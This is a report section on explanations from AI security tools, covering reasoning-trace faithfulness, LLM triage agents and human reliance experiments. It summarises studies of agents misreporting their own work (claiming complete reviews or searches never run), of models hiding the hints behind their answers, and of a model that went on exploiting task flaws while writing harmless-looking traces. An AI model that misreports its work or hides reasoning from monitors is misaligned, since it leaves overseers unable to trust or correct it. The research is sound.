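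This research doesn't apply to EPSS and Guided Response, whose decision trees have no neurons. It could apply to an investigation agent built on a language model, but a vendor that rents the model from another company may not have its weights either.

Having a tool's weights may also help an auditor less than one would expect. Liu and Yang repeated their audit on two small neural networks, this time giving the auditor the weights. The auditor's substitute models accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' scores, compared with 94.7% when it could only send queries. These networks had 25 known inputs and at most two hidden layers, so the result may not hold for larger ones. But for a SOC with a tool as small as these, a full list of the inputs and permission to send many queries would probably help more than the weights.

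## Reasons and investigation records written by language models

An investigation agent built on a language model writes out reasons for its verdicts in ordinary English. It generates these reasons like any other text, one likely word after another, which doesn't guarantee that they match whatever produced the verdict. A SOC that uses such an agent may therefore still need attributions or substitute models. The agent's searches are easier to verify than its reasons because ordinary software can log them.

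### How an agent handles an alert

Suppose the company in the running example replaces its scoring tool with an agent. After reading the alert, the model might search for earlier logins from the same address. A program runs the search on the SIEM and adds the results to the text the model reads next. The model might then look up the destination of the transfer. It continues until it reaches a verdict or runs out of permitted searches, and then writes a report.

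The system described in *CORTEX* divides the investigation of a security alert among several agents. One decides which of seven kinds of investigation the alert needs, such as a check on an unusual cloud login or a new user account. Others run the searches for each kind, and the last combines the findings. The system escalates the alert if any investigation finds grounds to do so. Its report contains a verdict, a short rationale, the addresses and accounts involved, and suggested follow-up questions.

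An analyst might see three kinds of text from such a system.

| Text | Example | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | "New address, but it's Friday, and this employee backs up on Fridays. Probably the backup." | The model, before its verdict |
| Justification | "Benign. The transfer matches the employee's weekly backup." | The model, after its verdict |
| Investigation record | Search: transfers from this machine, past 30 days. Result: four, each about 40 gigabytes, all to one backup service. | The software that runs the searches |

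An investigation record usually includes the model's conclusions as well, and those deserve the same caution as a justification.

Some vendors release only a summary of the trace. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary may leave out expressions of doubt and reversals, which a reader needs to judge how firm the conclusion is. A vendor may then rewrite the summary to make it clearer or more persuasive, which can move it further from the original reasoning.

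### Testing whether a trace is faithful

Researchers call the reasoning trace a chain of thought, or CoT, and many treat it as an explanation of the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using CoT also treated it as a way to make models interpretable.

The best-known test of this assumption plants a hint in a question. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with cues that pointed to a particular answer, such as the opinion of a supposed expert, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to models trained to write long traces before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

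Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, some of them released in early 2026. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint. It then answered them again with a hint pointing to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor favoured it. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the answer as influenced, and another language model judged whether the trace relied openly on the hint. The faithfulness rate is

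(influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers).

Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers that hints had influenced. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the hints that claimed the model had given the same answer before. The second kind is more relevant to a SOC, where an agent may read its own earlier verdict on a similar alert.

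These percentages depend heavily on how researchers judge the traces. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second method of judging the same traces raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. The results are therefore better evidence that omissions are common than that one model is more faithful than another.

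In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but the gap may also arise because answers to multiple-choice questions are often too short to include much reasoning. A customer who sees only the justification may miss an influence that appears in the trace.

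None of these tests used security alerts, but tickets in alert triage can contain similar hints. A colleague may have written "probably the backup again" on the ticket. The agent could dismiss the alert because of that note and then write a justification about transfer sizes instead. Counterfactual probing can reveal this if the analyst submits the incident several times with the note and several times without it. The repetition is necessary because a language model's answers vary.

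### The case for incomplete traces

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) distinguishes an incomplete account from a false one. A model's computation runs through many parallel steps, so any short description must omit most of them. Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models and found that many traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. In one of these tests, they replaced the trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been using the trace.

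They also sampled many traces for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the hint was about 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. They conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is really incompleteness. However, a model that mentioned a hint in only 13% of its traces would also have about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, and an analyst normally reads only one trace. For two subtler kinds of hint, extra attempts made almost no difference.

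*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, offers a more practical defence of reasoning traces. It examines whether traces contain enough information to monitor a model, even if they leave things out. METR gave models maths problems that they couldn't solve unaided, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. Some clues were too complicated to use without written working. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed its working.

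METR also had another model read the problem and the trace, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the first model had used one. This detector flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 3.8% of the runs that didn't. It did almost as well on simple clues that the traces often didn't mention, presumably because those traces contained no real solution to the problem. If only one run in 100 used a clue, about four in five of the detector's warnings would be false.

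METR's argument is strongest for tasks that require a model to write out its reasoning, such as planning a complicated deception. A model can follow a colleague's note without writing out any reasoning. Triage involves both kinds of task, so a trace may be a good guide to how an agent connected six events across three machines but a poor guide to why it believed the note.

A detector's success doesn't always show that the reasoning trace was useful. Li and colleagues had a language model detect answers that a planted expert opinion had changed, and it was right in all 22 cases. But the detector was also given the correct answers, and a simple rule that checked only the final answers was right in all 22 cases too.

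*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that Guan and colleagues found most leading models fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. In the paper's own experiments, correct answers to school maths problems often came with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised bad reasoning in a model's traces during training. The model kept exploiting flaws in its tasks but wrote traces that looked harmless. A vendor that trains its agent to write traces that customers like could therefore make those traces less informative.

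### Reports that claim more than the agent did

An agent's report also describes what the agent did, which anyone with a record of its actions can check. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents had opened the files they were supposed to review. They gave 12 models five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to describe the scope of their reviews. The files were short enough for every model to read in full. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

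Agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). They falsely reported a complete review in 409 of those 774 runs and didn't disclose the gap in another 213, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. The models included several of 2026's strongest. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading was 59% for Claude Opus 5 and 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely reported a complete review missed about 1.8 times as many planted defects as agents that opened every file.

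Even an accurate report covers little of the agent's work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with their logs in 5,851 real programming sessions and found that the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. That isn't necessarily a fault, since readers don't need a list of every file opened. But the reports also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely as the work departed from it. In triage, a report could therefore describe the searches the agent intended to run rather than the ones it ran.

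In some reports, an agent describes an action it really took but concludes too much from it. In one case in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent tested whether a plugin would start, using a stand-in for the program the plugin had to connect to. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. The paper recommends that reports state what each action establishes. This test established only that the plugin could start with the stand-in.

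Systems with several agents can spread such errors, because agents use each other's reports as evidence. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes an agent that reported a comprehensive search, although the record contained no searches by that agent. The main agent then presented the finding as confirmed.

### Why the agents in ALERT-BENCH missed attacks

Researchers can also use records to find out why an agent reaches wrong verdicts. Tsegai and colleagues kept a full record of all 6,235 investigations in their test of five agent designs. The test, ALERT-BENCH, replays a company network's recorded logs through a working SIEM, which raises alerts on both attacks and ordinary activity. In each investigation, the agent received one alert and had to find its own evidence without seeing the correct answer. All five designs used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

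| Design | How it reaches a decision | Attacks missed, out of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Runs up to three searches and decides | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) |
| ReAct | Runs up to five searches, choosing each one after reading the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Investigates three times and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) |
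| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) |

The figures for Self-Refine and ReAct were calculated from the study's totals. More computation didn't bring better results. Direct-Prompt processed about 5,000 tokens per alert, while Chain-of-Verification processed about 33,000 and missed the most attacks.

Empty searches were a large part of the problem. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding no records. But an empty result shows only that one search found nothing, perhaps because it covered the wrong hour or machine.

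Dismissing an alert when a search finds no records is usually correct, because most alerts are harmless. Across the five designs, 1,148 investigations found no records and ended in dismissal, and 937 of those dismissals (82%) were correct. The other 211 were missed attacks, about a third of all attacks missed. Some of these attacks may have left little evidence to find, so the empty searches may not have caused every wrong dismissal.

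Self-review made the agent's decisions less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 mistakes and introducing 79. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 132. False alarms rose from 8 to 65 with Self-Refine, while the number of attacks caught fell from 121 to 67 with Chain-of-Verification. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had only reinterpreted records it already had. A report that the agent double-checked its conclusion should therefore give an analyst little reassurance.

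Most designs also gathered less evidence before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. A SOC would want the opposite, since wrong dismissals are harder to notice.

### AIDA's separate challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct these faults. It has four parts. The Strategist chooses searches, then commits to a proposed verdict and cites the evidence for it. The Executor, ordinary software with no language model, runs the searches and logs each one as successful, empty or failed. The Adversary receives the proposed verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. The Judge then decides or asks for another round of searches, with a maximum of three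 rounds.

Everything goes into an append-only record, so the agents can add entries but can't alter old ones. The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs either evidence of a harmless explanation or a sufficiently thorough investigation.

One alert concerned an employee's successful login to an email server. The Strategist found seven logins to the same account within three minutes, decided they looked automated, and proposed classifying the alert as an attack, with 95% confidence. The Adversary objected that all seven came from one internal address and that the record contained no failed attempts, which was consistent with an email program reconnecting. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

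AIDA missed only 7 of the 225 attack alerts and sent few harmless alerts to people. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly changing an escalation to a dismissal. Since these were its only changes and no investigation went to a second round, the Strategist had already proposed escalation for every attack that AIDA caught.

A smaller test on 300 alerts supports this reading. The Strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, as many as the full system, and used less than a fifth as many tokens. It raised five false alarms, while the full system raised one. When only the Judge was removed from the full system, so that the Adversary made the final decision, there were nine false alarms.

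Much of AIDA's advantage may therefore come from the Strategist's instructions. According to these instructions, a lack of related events is not evidence that an alert is harmless, and for scanning attacks the alert may contain the only sign of the attack. Nearly all the attack alerts in this test came from scanning, and the researchers had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. Giving Direct-Prompt the same instructions would show how much the separate roles add. The results so far suggest that the roles mainly reduce false alarms.

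Tsegai and colleagues compared the five ordinary designs on only one attack scenario. They also ran AIDA on a second recording from the same collection, with 337 alerts and a wider range of attacks, including password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. In the case it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs and found nothing but the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge agreed with the dismissal because they relied on the same incomplete evidence.

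GPT-4.1 is now far behind the best models, and stronger ones might do better in all of these designs. AIDA's results varied widely with the model. On the 300 alerts, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1, while Llama 3.1 8B detected only 5 of the 54 attacks. A SOC can't assume that a vendor's agent is reliable just because its design resembles AIDA's.

### Checking a record and checking a reason

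Suppose the agent in the running example dismisses the alert and writes, "The transfer was the weekly backup, and nobody else has logged in from this address." The analyst can check both claims against the record.

| Claim in the report | What the record contains | What the analyst can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The transfer was the weekly backup | A search of the past 30 days, with four similar transfers to one backup service | The claim has support if today's transfer went there too |
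| Nobody else has logged in from this address | A search of one machine over the past hour, with no results | The search was too narrow to support the claim |

The analyst can repeat the second search across every machine for the past month. If that search fails because the SIEM is offline, the record should mark it as failed, as AIDA's Executor does, because a failed search can look the same in a written report as one that found nothing.

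The record doesn't show whether the agent dismissed the alert because of the backup history. The agent may have followed the colleague's note and cited the backups afterwards, and the analyst would see the same searches and justification either way. The agent's actual reason matters little for judging this alert, because the earlier backups are evidence whether or not the agent used them. It matters more to an engineer who needs to know whether the agent will dismiss the next alert that carries such a note.

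A stated reason can also be factually wrong, and language models are unreliable at detecting such errors. Li and colleagues used three OpenAI models to grade other models' analyses of possible security flaws in code. The graders were given the code, the reasoning, the conclusion and a reference answer. For one model's 59 analyses, their majority grade matched a human's 42% of the time, whereas grading every analysis as correct would have matched 53% of the time. Among analyses from three models, the graders identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones.

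In one of these analyses, the model wrote that hidden null characters would make a program copy too much text into a small space. All three grader models accepted this coherent explanation, but the overflow could not happen that way because the copying functions stop at the same null character as the function that measures the text. Two human experts who graded the same analyses agreed with each other moderately well. The graders were not the newest models, and Li and colleagues expect stronger ones to do better. Fluent explanations can mislead human readers too, and running the supposed exploit is a better test of a claim like this one than reading the explanation.

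Using a language model to compare claims with the record carries a similar risk. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model check agents' claims against their logs, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. They found 63 of the claims unsupported, but the model had accepted 37 of those. Simpler programs can do part of the job more reliably, such as confirming that the cited search exists, succeeded, and covered the right machine and dates.

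The record is only as trustworthy as the software that keeps it. If the agent writes the log or can edit it, the record is just the agent's own account of what it did. The record also can't contain evidence the agent never looked for, so the analyst has to work out which searches are missing. That takes experience, which tier 1 analysts often lack.

### Long traces and short deadlines

Analysts often have only one to five minutes per alert, according to *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In Young's tests, the typical trace for one multiple-choice question ranged from 827 tokens for the model with the shortest traces to 3,818 for the model with the longest. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, reading one trace would take about two and a half to twelve minutes.

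The agent also needs time. *CORTEX* reports a median of 152 seconds per alert for its group of agents, compared with 45 seconds for a single agent with the same tools and 28 seconds for a model without any. The extra time reduced the false-positive rate from the single agent's 24.9% to 14.2%, but if the five minutes start when the alert arrives, the analyst has only about half of them left. AIDA took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, or roughly $1,100 a day for a SOC with 10,000 daily alerts.

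Zhao and colleagues shorten the reasoning itself. To prepare training examples, they have a language model explain an alert's classification in 10 to 15 steps. They score each step by how sensitive the probability of the correct label is to small changes in that step, then divide the score by the step's length in tokens. They select the steps with the highest results until they reach a length limit, which usually leaves three to five steps. A second model learns from these examples to write a few bullet points and then a verdict.

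The system graded the risk of alerts correctly 94.2% of the time, which Zhao and colleagues report is 4.1 percentage points higher than with long traces. The reduction in tokens is unclear, because the paper describes it both as 68% fewer tokens and as using 68% of the original tokens. The results suggest that a model doesn't need a long trace to be accurate, but they don't show that an analyst can catch a wrong verdict from five bullet points. The method has no rule for keeping evidence against the verdict, and in the running example the most useful bullet point might be that the address is new.

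A short report can save time without hiding evidence if each statement links to the search behind it. The analyst can then open the one or two results that matter most and ignore the trace, while the full record remains available for an audit. The report should also state what each search covered, as in "no other logins on this machine in the past hour".

No analyst is waiting on dismissed alerts, so a team can review some of them later without a time limit. Random sampling would find few of AIDA's mistakes, since only about 0.7% of the alerts it dismissed were attacks. With agents like the five ordinary designs, the team would find more mistakes by starting with alerts dismissed after every search came back empty. About 18% of those were attacks, compared with roughly 9% of the other dismissed alerts.

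## How explanations change acceptance and rejection in experiments

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still leave people accepting the same wrong recommendations. To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers give participants a mix of right and wrong AI advice, show explanations to only some participants, and compare the groups' decisions. Few of these experiments involve security, and even fewer involve working analysts.

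### Accepting more and deciding worse

Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right. Without explanations, an analyst accepts 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. With persuasive explanations, the same analyst accepts 79 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76 | 79 |
| Right recommendations rejected (under-reliance) | 4 | 1 |
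| Wrong recommendations accepted (over-reliance) | 14 | 18 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 6 | 2 |
| Total accepted | 90 | 97 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 81 |

Appropriate reliance means accepting the right recommendations and rejecting the wrong ones. The persuasive explanations raise acceptance from 90 to 97, but correct decisions fall from 82 to 81. A vendor that tracked only acceptance would think the explanations had worked. Tracking only accuracy would also miss most of the change, because seven decisions changed but the number of correct decisions fell by only one.

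Whether persuasive explanations increase or reduce harm depends on what the tool recommends. Suppose again that a missed attack does 10 units of harm and a needless response does 1. If all 100 recommendations are to isolate a machine, the persuasive explanations reduce the harm from 54 units to 28, because the analyst leaves fewer intruders connected. If all 100 are to dismiss an alert, the harm rises from 144 units to 181, because the analyst accepts more wrong recommendations, each of which is a missed attack.

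### Experiments with people who know security

In *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026), 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge worked with an AI on blocking malicious internet domains. Some saw explanations of the AI's output and others didn't. Those who saw explanations reported lower trust in the AI afterwards. They neither performed better nor found the task more demanding.

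The participants' comments suggest they judged domains by their own criteria. Roch and colleagues think seeing how the AI classified domains may have created ambiguity and mistrust. For example, someone who judges domains by age might trust a correct verdict less after learning that the model relied on the length of the name.

Lower trust is appropriate when a tool makes more mistakes than its users had assumed, but here it did not improve performance. The experiment is good evidence against a large benefit from explanations, though it could easily have missed a small one. With two groups of about 70 people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

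*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four types of explanation. Rajhans, a software engineering manager at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, recruited 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students, who each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of display. One display showed the AI's confidence as a bar, and another gave its reasons in two or three sentences. The counterfactual display stated what would have changed the verdict, and sometimes had sliders for trying other values. The combined display showed a confidence bar that the user could expand to read more.

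| | Confidence | Written reasons | Counterfactual | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The written reasons were the quickest to use, but less experienced participants sometimes accepted them uncritically. Counterfactuals took longer and felt like more work, but people made better decisions with them. The difference in accuracy between the combined display and the written reasons was statistically significant, although it amounts to only about 11 of the 96 decisions made with each display.

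These results don't show that explanations are better than no explanation, because every display included some kind of explanation. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI was right. If it was right 85% of the time, participants would have done better by accepting every recommendation than they did with even the best display.

### The average effect across 33 studies

Most experiments on explanations come from outside security. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 of them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary that gives more weight to the more precise results. In every study, people had to choose between answers that were objectively right or wrong. Haag measured the effect of explanations as

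(average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of the scores.

An effect of 0.5 therefore means that explanations raised the average by half of the typical spread between people.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
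| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Most of the benefit comes from the AI's predictions, and explanations add very little. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.09 means that a random person with explanations outscores a random person without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. A vendor that compared analysts using its AI with explanations to analysts using no AI could credit the explanations with a gain that came almost entirely from the predictions.

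Even 0.09 may be too high. The weakest studies, such as those with unclear methods of assigning people to groups, reported the largest benefits. When Haag excluded studies with a high risk of bias, the effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. An experiment would need about 3,900 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, so it is unsurprising that Roch and colleagues found no improvement with 139.

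Few of the studies behind this small average seem to have found a large benefit. Removing the five most extreme results left an average effect of 0.10 and eliminated most of the disagreement between the studies. By type of explanation, the effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance. The advantage Rajhans found for counterfactuals may have come from the sliders or the small sample.

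The meta-analysis measures only overall accuracy, so an effect near zero could mean that less under-reliance was offset by more over-reliance, as in the example of 100 recommendations. It also doesn't show whether faithful explanations help more than unfaithful ones. Haag could not examine the explanations' validity or the AI's accuracy, because most studies either didn't report them or were too similar to compare.

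### Phishing warnings

Phishing messages imitate a trusted organisation to steal passwords or money. In *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025) tested warnings about such messages on 750 members of the public. Participants thought they were testing a new email program. Their inbox contained 14 emails, two of which were phishing. A warning with an explanation appeared if they clicked a link in either phishing email or in one of the genuine emails. The warning for the genuine email simulated a false alarm. Participants could then go back or continue to the site.

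One group saw explanations written by experts. Four other groups saw explanations written by a language model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 70B. The models' explanations pointed out a suspicious feature, such as a misleading web address, or described a change that would have made the email safe. The table shows how often people continued past the models' warnings.

| Type of explanation | Continued to a phishing site | Continued to the genuine site |
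|---|---|---|
| Suspicious feature | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Counterfactual | 12.0% | 10.0% |

People obeyed the false warning about as often as the real ones. Only 10% to 14% made the correct decision to continue to the genuine site. Someone who saw all three warnings and behaved in line with these averages would choose correctly 64% of the time with feature explanations and 62% with counterfactuals, compared with about 67% for someone who obeyed every warning. By this report's definition, the warnings were not assessable.

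Cau and colleagues describe the lower figure for counterfactuals on the false alarm as a strength. But by the criterion in their methods section, a higher figure is better there because it means people recognised the mistake. The difference between the two types of explanation could also be due to chance.

Participants in the experiment had little reason to question a warning, because they did not need to reach the site and lost nothing by going back. An analyst who wrongly isolates a machine, by contrast, will face complaints. Most participants were also not professionals, so the results apply more to the employees whom a SOC protects than to its analysts.

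Explanations can still protect people from real phishing. Cau and colleagues left out a group without explanations because an earlier experiment had already compared people with and without them. In that experiment, explanations reduced the share of people continuing to phishing sites from 20.8% to 11.8%. For an email user, that reduction may justify some unnecessary caution.

People's opinions of a warning were a poor guide to how well it protected them. Participants found Llama's explanations easier to understand than experts' explanations. Yet 14.6% of those who saw Llama's feature explanations continued to the phishing sites, compared with 7.5% for Claude's, a difference just short of statistical significance. A SOC that chooses the tool whose explanations analysts find clearest could pick the less effective tool.

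Saha Roy, Torres and Nilizadeh (2025), in *Explain, Don't Just Warn!*, tested whether explanations teach people to judge sites for themselves. Half of their 150 participants saw the standard Google warning for four phishing sites. The other half saw warnings that marked up to four suspicious features on a picture of each site. Everyone then judged eight new sites, half of them phishing, without any warnings.

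The group that had seen explanations judged an average of 6.44 of the eight sites correctly, compared with about five for the other group. Those who had seen explanations recognised 87% of the phishing sites, compared with 60% for the others. They also recognised more of the genuine sites, 74% compared with 65%, so they had not simply become more suspicious. The benefit was greatest for those who knew least about security at the start.

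This benefit is much larger than the one the meta-analysis found, but of a different kind. Haag excluded studies in which people got explanations only after finishing a task, to help them with the next one. Saha Roy and colleagues also chose test sites with the same kinds of suspicious features as those in the warnings, and tested people in the same session. Participants had to write down why each of the first four sites was suspicious, which probably made them read the explanations more carefully than an analyst with a full queue would.

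The explanations described features of the websites, not how the detector worked. After Google's system flagged a site, a separate language model searched the page for 26 common signs of phishing. A check of 1,368 features that the model had identified on real sites found that 96% were accurate. The participants therefore learned from evidence about the websites, which Google's system may or may not have used.

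### Do explanations make the AI look competent?

One proposed cause of over-reliance is that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested this idea with 200 members of the public. For each of 12 used cars, participants judged whether it was worth more than $15,000, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw SHAP attributions for the AI's answer. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI was right exactly half the time.

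On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times. Afterwards, they rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and that this had two opposing effects on harmful switches. Perceived transparency itself was associated with fewer harmful switches (a coefficient of −0.255). But people who found the AI transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the result, and these beliefs were associated with more harmful switches, together contributing +0.428. The total was +0.173, so people who found the AI more transparent followed more bad advice overall.

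The evidence that explanations caused this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The researchers randomly assigned people to see explanations, but they could not randomly assign the belief that the AI is competent. Participants answered the questionnaire after the task, so those who had followed the AI may have rated it highly to justify their choices. The correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was only 0.105. With 200 people, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large about one time in seven.

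Perceived transparency also had almost the same total association with useful switches (0.174) as with harmful ones (0.173). The simplest reading is that people who found the AI transparent followed its advice more, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling good advice from bad.

Two sets of results fit poorly with the competence theory. Participants in the research by Roch and colleagues knew the subject and trusted the AI less after seeing explanations. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026), by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 298 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations had no significant effect on how often they accepted wrong advice.

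In that experiment, people's reported trust explained only about 6% of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI. Explanations that raise trust may therefore have little effect on decisions, and a drop in trust doesn't mean people have started rejecting advice.

How a tool phrases its reasons may affect acceptance more than whether it gives any. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) observed people triaging alerts in a simulated SOC. Participants were more likely to accept assertive recommendations than hedged ones, and some mentioned the tone when they explained why they accepted.

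Malamas and Koutras also report that participants who saw the tool make an early mistake stayed sceptical even after it improved. This finding is hard to interpret because they say all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, so everyone should have seen the same early mistakes. Misleading explanations can also keep readers trusting wrong outputs, particularly on difficult tasks, according to *When AI Persuades* (2026).

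### Is checking too much work?

Another possible cause is that accepting a recommendation takes one click, while checking it takes time and effort. Checking is worthwhile if

(chance that the recommendation is wrong) × (chance that the check reveals this) × (harm avoided) > (cost of the check).

Suppose a tool is wrong one time in five, a check catches half of its mistakes, and catching one saves the company an hour of work. Each check then saves six minutes on average, so an analyst should check if doing so takes less than six minutes. An explanation can help by making the check faster or more likely to reveal a mistake. An explanation that only describes the model's reasoning may do neither, and reading it adds to the time the check takes.

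Rajhans's results fit this account. The written reasons were quick to read and easy to accept, while the counterfactuals gave people something to try out and led to more accurate decisions but required more work. An analyst on a busy shift might not do that extra work. In the study by Roch and colleagues, explanations added no perceived workload and brought no improvement. Perhaps participants did little extra checking, or they may have checked and learned nothing useful.

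Most of these experiments probably exaggerate the problem. Spillner and colleagues paid each participant £3, and wrong answers had no real consequences, so participants had little reason to check carefully. An analyst who is accountable for a missed attack has a stronger reason to check, but also has more alerts waiting.

### Do experts ignore explanations?

Experts may gain little from explanations because they already have their own ways of judging a case. Roch and colleagues' participants seem to have relied on their own methods. The results on phishing sites are also consistent with this, since the people who knew least gained most. One of Rajhans's participants valued counterfactuals for testing whether the AI's logic matched their own.

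A mismatch between the model's reasons and the expert's doesn't show which is wrong. The model may have learned a pattern that experts haven't noticed, or it may have learned a quirk of its training data. An expert who rejects every verdict with unfamiliar reasons will catch some mistakes but also reject some of the tool's best advice, so overall accuracy may barely change. To test this properly, researchers would have to report separately how experts respond to right and wrong advice, with and without explanations.

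Spillner and colleagues measured knowledge only by asking people whether they knew enough. Those who felt knowledgeable reported more trust in the AI but were no more or less likely to accept its wrong advice. This result is weak evidence about security professionals, because knowing how universities work is much easier than knowing how to recognise an intruder.

### Calibrated confidence scores

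A tool could replace explanations with a calibrated score for how likely each recommendation is to be right. This helps only if the scores vary enough to separate safer recommendations from riskier ones.

Suppose the tool in the 100-recommendation example gives 60 recommendations a score of 0.95, and 57 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a score of about 0.58, and 23 of those are right. The analyst can check a recommendation and reach the correct decision 80% of the time. Checking all 100 would give 80 correct decisions, the same as accepting everything. Accepting the 60 higher-scoring recommendations and checking only the other 40 would give 57 + 32 = 89 correct decisions. The analyst would make more correct decisions with fewer checks, without learning anything about the model's reasons.

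A calibrated probability can also be combined with the cost of mistakes. Let *q* be the probability that there is an intruder. Isolating the machine does an average of 1 × (1 − *q*) units of harm, and leaving it connected does 10 × *q*. Isolation is the better choice when *q* is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. In general, the threshold is

(cost of a needless response) / (cost of a needless response + cost of a missed attack).

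An analyst who waits for the tool to be 50% sure is therefore waiting far too long, if those costs are realistic.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose showing analysts this threshold beside the calibrated score. In simulated triage on a public dataset of network traffic, they report that their method reduced the total penalty for mistakes by orders of magnitude. However, no people took part, and the simulated analysts followed fixed rules, escalating alerts above 0.7 with the uncalibrated scores and above 0.09 with the calibrated ones. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the lower threshold, which would catch more attacks even with the uncalibrated scores.

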